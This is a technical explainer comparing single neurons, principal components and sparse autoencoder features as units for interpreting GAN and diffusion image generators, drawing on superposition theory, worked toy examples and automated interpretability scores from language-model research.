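# Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and principal components as units for interpreting image generators

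## The three units and what it means for one to be specific

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a text prompt, into a picture. It does this through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, its activation, which later layers take as input. Any explanation of why a generated church has a tree beside it would have to involve these lists. But nobody can make sense of a thousand unlabelled numbers at once, so a researcher has to break the list into smaller units and work out what each one stands for.

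Researchers mostly choose among three units. A neuron is a single number in the list. A principal component is a direction along which many of the numbers vary together, found with a standard statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA). The third unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation with only a few of them. Each direction is called a dictionary feature, or SAE feature.

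Many researchers now prefer SAE features because they consider them cleaner than the alternatives. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported that their features were more interpretable and more monosemantic (closer to one meaning each) than neurons or principal components of the same language model. This may not hold for image generators, and whether it does depends largely on what "interpretable" means.

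### How the generators work and where their activations sit

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the older of the two main kinds of image generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two networks in competition. The generator G takes a random vector z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator takes a real or generated image and outputs a probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator alone makes each image in a single pass.

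The generator is a chain of layers. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split this chain at a chosen layer, so that the first part turns z into an activation and the second part turns the activation into an image. In their GANs, the second part receives only the activation, so the activation must contain information about every visible object. The remaining question is how it encodes that information. The activation is a grid, usually coarser than the image, with a vector of numbers at each position. In one layer of their dining-room generator, each vector has 512 entries. Taking the same entry at every position gives a small greyscale map called a channel.

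A diffusion model makes an image in many passes. Its training starts from real images and spoils them with noise. In the notation of Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the spoiled image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original image, ε is random Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t, and it learns to predict ε, with the squared error as its loss. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise, lets the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Peebles and Xie used 250 such steps in their evaluations. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used 50 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a popular text-to-image model. Some later models, such as SDXL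 Turbo, need only one to four.

Most large diffusion models denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. A separate autoencoder compresses the image. In Peebles and Xie's set-up, it turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each. A decoder turns the final denoised grid back into pixels.

The denoising network comes in two designs. A U-Net shrinks the grid in stages down to a bottleneck, then enlarges it again. Editing studies call the activations at the bottleneck h-space. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training text-to-image models with little data, mainstream models used U-Nets until about 2023 and then moved towards transformers, the architecture behind language models. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence of vectors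 through a stack of similar blocks without shrinking it. With two-by-two patches, the 32-by-32 grid gives 256 vectors, and in Peebles and Xie's largest model each vector has 1,152 entries.

Transformer blocks, which many U-Nets also contain, add to their input instead of replacing it. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write this for one position of the grid as

output = input + T(input, prompt)

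where T is the computation inside the block. In the text-to-image U-Net they studied, the prompt enters through cross-attention, an operation that mixes information from the words into every image position. The running sum that passes from block to block is the residual stream. So "the activation of a layer" can mean the running sum, or the update that one block adds to it, or the numbers inside the block before it produces that update. The distinction sounds pedantic, but it affects comparisons. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the updates, which form a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,280 entries. The neurons that they compared with these SAEs sit inside the block, in ten small fully connected layers, and there are 51,200 of them per block.

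An activation vector in a diffusion model is identified by its layer, its position in the image and the denoising step. A GAN has no denoising steps, so layer and position are enough.

### Three ways to divide up an activation

Let h be the activation vector at one such address, and let d be its length.

A **neuron** is one coordinate, h_i, usually taken just after a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to think that single coordinates matter in the network (that they form a "privileged basis"). That reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect meaningful features to line up with coordinates. In a convolutional network, including the GANs above, "neuron" here means a whole channel.

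**Principal components.** To find them, one collects many activations and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. A principal component is a unit vector v that satisfies

C v = λ v

The vector v is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The reading of a component on an activation h is v · (h − μ), which can be positive or negative, so a component has two ends. Which end is positive is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the same equation. A label such as "smiling" for one end does not explain the other.

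**SAE features.** An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes

s = σ(W_enc(h − b) + b′)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + … + s_n f_n

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function. Each f_j is a dictionary feature, a learned direction with d entries, and s_j is its strength on this input. The dictionary usually contains several times as many features as h has entries. Surkov and colleagues, for example, used 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 entries. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most s_j at zero.

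There are two common ways to keep them at zero. In the ReLU version, σ is the ReLU and the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖s‖₁

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ (no relation to the eigenvalue above) sets the price of using them. What one would really like to penalise is the number of nonzero strengths, but standard training methods cannot efficiently minimise a count, so the sum stands in for it. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on language models, and *CASL* (2026) does the same with a diffusion U-Net, treating every image position as a separate vector.

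As a side effect, the substitute penalty pulls all strengths towards zero, including those of features that ought to be strong, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK version drops the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The encoder computes all n strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher then picks the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. Tinaz and colleagues and Surkov and colleagues both used TopK for their diffusion models.

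As an invented example with d = 2, suppose the mean activation is zero and PCA has found the components (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). An SAE with k = 1 has learned three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and measures each by its dot product with h. For the activation (3, 4), the neuron values are 3 and 4, the component values are 5 and 0, and the SAE keeps only its last feature, at strength 5. For (3, 0), the neuron values are 3 and 0, the component values are 1.8 and −2.4, and the SAE keeps only its first feature, at strength 3. The SAE needs only one number for each of these activations because it has three directions for a two-dimensional space. For (4, 3), however, it keeps the last feature at strength 4.8 and rebuilds the activation as (2.88, 3.84), while the neurons and the components still describe it exactly.

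| | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many there are | d | at most d | chosen by the researcher, usually several times d |
| At right angles to each other | yes | yes | no, since there are more than d |
| Sparse (mostly zero on a given input) | sometimes, depending on the nonlinearity | no | yes, by design |
| Need training | no | no, but need a sample of activations | yes |
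| Rebuild the activation exactly | yes | yes, if one keeps them all | no |

The bottom row of the table matters because an SAE's dictionary leaves out something that the network uses, and studying the dictionary can't show what is missing. When Surkov and colleagues allowed ten active features out of 5,120, the rebuilt updates captured between 59 and 74 percent of the variance, depending on the block. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

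Good reconstruction and high sparsity do not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation from a single feature, by having a direction for every possible activation, but would have no structure. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) note in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that neurons are part of the model, whereas SAE features are learned approximations of it. A bad result for an SAE feature can therefore be due to a flaw in the SAE rather than in the generator.

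Principal components and SAE features also depend on the data used to compute them. In a diffusion model, this includes the choice of denoising steps. The network reuses its weights at every step, so neuron 40 is the same neuron throughout, but a component that PCA finds in early, noisy steps may not exist in late ones. Tinaz and colleagues dealt with this by training separate SAEs for early, middle and late denoising.

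### What "interpretable" runs together

Suppose someone looks at the twenty images on which a unit is most active, sees trees in all of them and calls it an interpretable tree unit. That person may be making at least three claims, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

A unit can be specific in the sense that it responds to only one thing. Such a unit is called monosemantic, while one that responds to several unrelated things, such as trees and sofas, is polysemantic. Cunningham and colleagues describe the ideal monosemantic feature as one that activates only on text with a single real-world property. Checking for this involves looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. In their language model, the residual stream coordinate that best matched apostrophes represented different things at different activation levels, so looking only at its highest values would have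 been misleading.

A stricter claim is that the unit responds to trees only, and to trees always. This needs two numbers:

specificity = the share of cases with the unit active in which the concept is present

sensitivity = the share of cases with the concept present in which the unit is active

In medicine, "specificity" is the share of people without a condition who test negative. The equivalent for a unit is the share of cases without the concept in which it stays inactive. For a rare concept, that share can be very high even when most of the unit's activity is on the wrong things, so it would be a poor measure here. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, require both sensitivity and specificity, meaning that a neuron should be active on "all and only" the texts that fit its description. If the description is "years between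 2000 and 2003", a neuron that stays inactive on "2001" lacks sensitivity, and one that is active on "pizza" lacks specificity. They treat the description as a prediction about the neuron, so their "precision" is sensitivity as used here, and their "recall" is specificity.

A unit can be monosemantic and still insensitive. One of Cunningham and colleagues' features was active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other features covered the apostrophes in words like "don't" and "we'll". Tian and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. For each of 2,061 SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, they showed another language model 15 texts on which the feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with a high automated interpretability score, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer,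 and 23 on a fifth or fewer. That is about 6 percent, so the problem is real but affects a minority, at least among the features that survived the filtering. (Nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 features they sampled did not, many because they were too rarely active to test.)

Specificity also depends on how broad the description is. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a method for scoring descriptions of units in language models, acknowledge that a feature may encode several unrelated topics and still score well if its description covers all of them. For example, "trees or sofas" could be a perfectly specific label for a polysemantic unit. A specificity score alone therefore cannot establish whether a unit is monosemantic.

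Specificity also depends on what counts as active. Most SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs, so "active" can mean "not zero". A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so measuring its specificity requires choosing a cutoff and a sign, and the result depends on that choice. Neurons fall in between. Bau and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each pair of channel and concept, choosing the value that made the channel's on-off map most informative about where the concept was in the image.

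Checking what a unit responds to is harder in an image generator than in a classifier. A classifier receives a finished picture, so one can check whether it shows a tree. A diffusion model in its early steps has only noise and a prompt, so researchers usually look for the concept in the finished image, at the position that matches the activation. This approach has some support, because Tinaz and colleagues could predict the rough layout of the final image from the SAE features at the first step, when the model's own estimate of the image showed nothing recognisable.

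Finally, calling a unit a "tree unit" implies that it makes the trees, so that changing it changes the trees and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Activations alone cannot establish this. Bau and colleagues warn that a channel may match an object closely without causing it, and Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Later layers might not use the channel, or other channels might carry the same information and make up for its loss.

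Monosemanticity, specificity and sensitivity are assessed by observation, which means running the model, recording the activations and comparing them with what the image or text contains. To assess effects on the output, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and checking how the output changes. The evidence below starts with observation and then moves to intervention.

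For all three units the basic intervention is the same. One replaces h with

h′ = h + α v

where α is the strength of the change. For a neuron, v is its coordinate axis, and setting the neuron to zero is the case α = −h_i. For a principal component, v is the component itself, and for an SAE feature it is f_j. Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues add f_j to the original activation in this way, and do not send the whole activation through the SAE, because the reconstruction error would otherwise change the image as well. There is one asymmetry. A neuron or a component is measured and changed along the same direction, but an SAE detects a feature with a row of W_enc and writes it with f_j, and the two can differ. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be equal, partly because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be much the same.

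To judge whether such an edit is specific, one has to measure how much the intended thing changed and how much everything else did. Both measurements are needed because an edit too weak to do anything leaves the rest of the image intact, and an edit that replaces the whole scene may still add the intended tree. Some causal tests don't include both. For example, the "faithfulness" score of Puri and colleagues measures how much more often the concept appears in a language model's output after a change to the unit, but not what else appears with it.

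## What theory predicts about each unit

The theoretical case for SAEs starts from the limited size of a network's layers. An image generator has to represent many things, such as trees, fur, fog and the edges of tables, but one of its layers may have only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers per position. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap, so that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition.

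A "feature" here, or "underlying feature", is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A dictionary feature is only an SAE's estimate of such a property.

### Why overlapping directions can work

Suppose that each underlying feature i has a direction f_i of length 1, and that an activation is the sum of the features present:

h = x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 + … + x_n f_n

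Here x_i is the strength of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. (This is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, and some concepts seem to break it.) A later layer can read feature j with a dot product:

f_j · h = x_j + Σ_{i≠j} x_i (f_i · f_j)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but only d such directions fit into d dimensions. Far more directions fit if they only need to be almost at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with d. A layer can therefore hold many more than d features if the network can tolerate some interference.

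The amount of interference depends on how many features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number, h = x_1 − x_2, stores two features. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and its value is 1 when present. A later layer reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless both features are present. In that case h is zero, so both look absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the layer stored only the first feature. Superposition is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. The ReLU is essential, because the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

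Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never used superposition. Its loss is roughly

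Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where W_i is the direction the network learned for feature i and I_i is the feature's importance. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap. Adding the ReLU removes the cost of a negative overlap as long as only one feature is active.

Images seem to meet the sparsity condition fairly well. As Elhage and colleagues point out, most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head. But superposition causes the least interference between features that are rarely active together, and features can each be rare without meeting that condition. Windows and doors, for example, may both be rare and still usually appear together. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together had perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that never occurred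 together had opposite directions.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic. Every underlying feature has to change at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes this to the pigeonhole principle.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features each sit on their own neuron. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles, so there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need, when random initial weights happen to assign several features to the same neuron and training leaves them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes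 in a trained model. Polysemantic neurons in an image generator are therefore weak evidence of superposition. If rotation were the only cause, the dictionary would not need to be larger than the layer.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example makes it possible to compare the three units exactly. Take a layer with two neurons and three underlying features:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), f_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

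The three feature directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the optimal arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two directions is −1/2. Suppose first that exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1.

If all three are equally frequent, the mean activation is zero and the covariance matrix is half the identity. The variance is then 1/2 in every direction, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes. A program would still return two components, but they would depend on random variation in the sample.

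If f_1 now occurs half the time and the other two features a quarter of the time each, the mean becomes (1/4, 0). The variance is 9/16 along the first axis and 3/8 along the second, and the covariance between them is zero. The first component is therefore (1, 0), along which f_1 has the opposite sign to the other two features. The second is (0, 1), along which f_2 and f_3 have opposite signs and f_1 is zero.

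Assume that an SAE has learned a dictionary of the three directions and uses the encoder s_j = ReLU(f_j · h). When f_1 is active, the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. The encoder therefore isolates each feature exactly, regardless of how often each one occurs.

| Active | Neurons | Neurons after a 30° rotation | Principal components | Dictionary features |
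|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1, 0 | 0.87, 0.5 | 0.75, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f_2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.87, 0.5 | −0.75, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| f_3 | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, −1 | −0.75, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| f_1 and f_2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The principal components work fairly well here if we read each end separately. The positive end of the first component picks out f_1, and the two ends of the second pick out f_2 and f_3. Only the negative end of the first is polysemantic. But this depends on the features having unequal frequencies and on there being so few of them. A layer with d dimensions has d components and so 2d ends, and a layer in heavy superposition has many more than 2d features.

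In the last row, two features are active together, and the activation is f_1 + f_2 = (1/2, √3/2). The encoder identifies the right features but returns strengths of 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 1 and 1. If all three features are active, the activation is zero, just as when none are, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

Rotating the layer's activations changes the neurons' readings but not those of the principal components or dictionary directions, which rotate with the activations. Before the rotation, the first neuron gives f_1 the opposite sign from the other features. After a rotation of 30 degrees, it gives f_1 and f_2 opposite signs and ignores f_3. If a later layer's weights undo the rotation, the generator produces the same image, so its behaviour can't show which version of the neurons is the natural one.

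### When single neurons should do well

That argument fails when a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the original layout, the ReLU turns f_1 into (1, 0) and f_2 into (0, 0.87), but it erases f_3 by turning it into (0, 0). After the 30-degree rotation, it leaves f_1 unchanged and reduces f_2 to (0, 0.5). The choice of axes affects what the ReLU preserves, so training can favor some arrangements of features relative to the axes over others. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues say that the neurons of convolutional networks and those inside a transformer's fully connected layers form a "privileged basis".

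A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer of a toy network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic and the network did not represent the five least important features. When the features were active between 20 and 50 percent of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two shared three. At 5 to 8 percent, all five neurons were polysemantic and together encoded eight features. The same network can therefore have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, with the monosemantic ones representing the most important features.

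For image generators, this predicts that GAN channels taken after a ReLU and neurons inside the small fully connected layers of a diffusion model have a fair chance of being specific. Coordinates of a diffusion transformer's residual stream are unlikely to be, because the stream has no privileged basis. Work on language models gives some support for this distinction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B when they used the neurons inside the fully connected layers instead of the layers' output coordinates. A comparison that takes its "neurons" from a space without a privileged basis therefore unfairly favours the SAE.

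### When principal components should do well

PCA also has a case in which it is exactly right. Suppose that

h = μ + a_1 u_1 + … + a_k u_k

where the directions u_i are at right angles, and the factors a_i are uncorrelated, average zero and have different variances λ_i. Then the covariance matrix is

C = λ_1 u_1 u_1ᵀ + … + λ_k u_k u_kᵀ

and multiplying by u_i gives C u_i = λ_i u_i. Each u_i is a principal component, so PCA recovers the true factors. Nothing in this calculation requires sparsity. In an image generator, overall brightness or the distance of the camera might be factors of this kind, since every picture has some value of each. They suit an SAE badly, because it would have to spend one of its few active features on them in every image.

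If the factors have equal variances, PCA returns an arbitrary rotation of them, as in the triangle with equal frequencies. PCA's directions are always at right angles, so if the true directions are not, PCA returns mixtures of them. Also, k can't exceed d. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), which uses SAEs on networks that represent images, gives the last two limits as its reason for avoiding PCA.

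*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) compared principal components and SAE features with galaxy properties from Galaxy Zoo, a project that classifies galaxies by their appearance. The first component separated smooth galaxies from those with discs or other structure, with a correlation of about 0.87. Theory expects PCA to succeed on a broad property like this, which every galaxy has to some degree. Past the 64th component, the correlations were no better than chance. SAE features past the 64th still correlated with Galaxy Zoo properties, though in a network trained with labels their average correlation fell from about 0.3 to about 0.1.

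PCA ranks directions by variance, and the directions with the most variance need not be the most meaningful. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for directions such as "country to capital" in the first layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The leading component mostly reflected word length, as in the difference between "Switzerland" and "Bern", and this hid the relation they were looking for.

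Correlation between features also helps PCA. In another toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional layer three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always present or absent together. When the features were very rare, the layer stored all six separately, with partners side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, each into a single direction (a + b)/√2, which is the pair's first principal component. In the densest case, the layer's solution was the same as PCA's.

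In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions to represent them. Features within each set took nearly perpendicular directions, while features from different sets overlapped. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA might be legitimate on inputs that involve only one such set. A GAN trained only on faces could be close to this situation, and a text-to-image model that draws anything is much further from it. Applying the result to real generators is a guess, since Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks.

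### Why an SAE may miss the right features

An SAE differs from PCA only in its nonlinearity and sparsity. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, notes that PCA already minimises reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are both linear. SAEs do fit language model activations better than PCA for the same number of coefficients. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two on nine language models, using 64 coefficients each in addition to the first component. Even when PCA used the 64 largest coefficients for each activation, it left 1.5 to 2.6 times as much variance unexplained as a standard SAE (43 percent against 21 for Gemma 2 2B). One would expect this gap if activations were sums of a few directions from a large set, but also partly because the SAE has a longer list of directions to choose from.

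PCA's only flaw may be that it uses the same components for all activations. *SplInterp* (2025), a theoretical paper on SAEs, proves that once the activations are divided into regions, the most accurate linear description of each region is a separate PCA. An SAE also divides activations into regions, according to which features are active, but it reconstructs them less accurately than these local PCAs would. It gives up accuracy for sparse codes that are supposed to be monosemantic, which is worthwhile only if the codes are in fact monosemantic.

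**Reconstruction error.** A bigger dictionary reduces the error but may never remove it. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve in which the unexplained share of variance is 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317) for a dictionary of n features. That gives about 31 percent with 16,384 features, 22 percent with a million, and never below 18.6 percent. This floor is an extrapolation, and other layers may have different ones. Some of the unexplained variance could be dense, which a sparse code handles poorly, and some could be curved. Language models represent the days of the week and the months on circles, and an SAE can only cover a curve with many features that each match a short stretch of it. Hue and viewing angle are natural places to look for the same problem in an image generator.

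A larger SAE dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. The training objective may favour this even when the network has no finer detail to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and co-workers on artificial data with exactly two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two, for nearly every sparsity penalty tried. Separate SAE features for oaks, pines and birches therefore don't prove that the generator distinguishes them.

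Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, called hedging. They merge features that tend to occur together, because one combined direction reduces the reconstruction error more than either feature would alone.

**Absorption** is a worse failure for anyone who wants a tree feature to be active on every tree. Let w_1 be the direction for "tree" and w_2, at right angles to it, the direction for "palm". Every palm is a tree, so a palm produces the activation w_1 + w_2, and any other tree produces w_1. A dictionary with the directions w_1 and w_2 needs two active features for a palm. A second dictionary measures its first feature with w_1 − w_2 and its second with w_2, and writes them as w_1 and w_1 + w_2. The strengths are 1 and 0 for an ordinary tree, and 0 and 1 for a palm, so the tree feature is inactive on palms. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and a palm needs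 only one active feature. Training an SAE to minimise the sum of the strengths, or limiting its number of active features, therefore favours the second dictionary.

The resulting "tree" feature is inactive on palms. It responds only to trees, so its specificity is perfect and only its sensitivity is reduced. Looking only at images where the feature is active therefore cannot reveal the fault. Superposition does not cause this, because the two directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues give the general form of this construction and also report a case from Gemma 2 2B. One feature detects words that begin with S but is inactive on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead. Removing the second feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption in this spelling task reached about 35 percent.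 A variant called the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, cut the rate from 49 to 5 percent in one comparison but explained two percentage points less variance. These measurements all concern spelling, so the rate for visual concepts could be quite different.

**Instability.** SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run can find a different dictionary. Researchers disagree about how different. In one test on GPT-2, 94 percent of the features from one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction). A later study found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. The unstable features lay in subspaces that did reappear, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Even stable features may not be basic units. Leask and co-workers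 trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it explained 55 percent of their variance by combining about four simpler directions for each. Neurons have none of these problems. PCA returns the same components from the same data, except where variances are nearly equal.

**Limits of a linear encoder.** In the triangle, the encoder gave the wrong strengths when two features were active, and no other weights would have fixed this. Suppose s_1 = ReLU(w · h + b) equals 1 whenever f_1 is present and 0 whenever it is absent. It must be 1 for both f_1 and f_1 + f_2, so w · f_2 must be zero. By the same reasoning, w · f_3 is zero. But f_1 = −(f_2 + f_3), so w · f_1 is also zero, and the encoder returns the same number for every activation, which contradicts the requirement. A search would still find the correct strengths for f_1 + f_2, because 1 and 1 are the only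 positive strengths that produce this activation with at most two features active.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must sometimes fail to find the correct sparse code, even when that code is recoverable in principle, if two or more features can be active together. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the SAE applies one formula learned in advance instead of searching for the best code for each input. The remedy is a stronger encoder, and in their tests on GPT-2 such encoders also produced more interpretable features.

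A decent reply is that the generator's own layers process their input with linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so the generator may also be unable to use a code that takes a search to decode. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Rajamanoharan and co-workers, who left it untested. In any case, the gap concerns how strongly a feature is active. The feature's direction can still be right, so the problem should matter more for measuring features than for steering with them.

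### How SAE features lie relative to the principal components

An SAE is also trained to reduce reconstruction error, so it too should tend to favour directions of large variance. For example, in the triangle with unequal frequencies, the most frequent feature, f_1, coincides with the first component, while the other two features lie at an angle to both components.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar in AlphaEarth, a model that turns observations of the Earth's surface into vectors. For five of the six leading principal components, the closest of 1,024 dictionary features was one of the six that contributed most to the reconstruction. The absolute cosine similarities ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, so the match was clear but loose. These features mostly encoded the region a pixel came from, which accounted for most of the variance.

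In language models, the overlap shows up among dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all words. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and that some of them reconstruct the first principal component. Pairs are expected because SAE feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of one component. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense features appeared, which suggests that the network itself contains dense signals.

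An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations can use many features on a high-variance direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that placed 593 features around one such direction, although scrambling it barely changed the language model's output. An SAE trained both to reconstruct activations and to preserve the output placed two features there.

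Any comparison between SAE features and principal components therefore depends on which SAE features it includes. The features that contribute most to the reconstruction may partly duplicate the leading components, so a test restricted to them would understate the difference. The superposition hypothesis predicts that SAEs have an advantage over PCA for the many rarer features, although splitting and absorption can affect those too.

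## Automated scores in language models

If the theory is right, SAE features should be easier to describe than neurons or principal components, at least for the rarer things a network represents. Testing this requires a measurement that works on thousands of units, too many to study by hand. Most tests have used language models, where a second language model can read the passages that activate a unit and describe what they have in common.

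### How the score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to other directions as well. Their version has four steps:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Record the unit's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
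2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them, with the activations, to GPT-4. GPT-4 writes a short description of when the unit is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

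If a_t is the real activation on token t, p_t is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

Σ_t (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (p_t − p̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that the description was no help.

Descriptions of most neurons score poorly. OpenAI's summary of "Language models can explain neurons in language models" covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, of which just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested the most confident of these descriptions and found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

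The newer detection score uses yes-or-no judgments instead of a correlation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 texts that activated a feature to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a description of the feature. A language model then read the description and a set of new texts, half of which activated the feature, and judged whether each text did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activated the feature.

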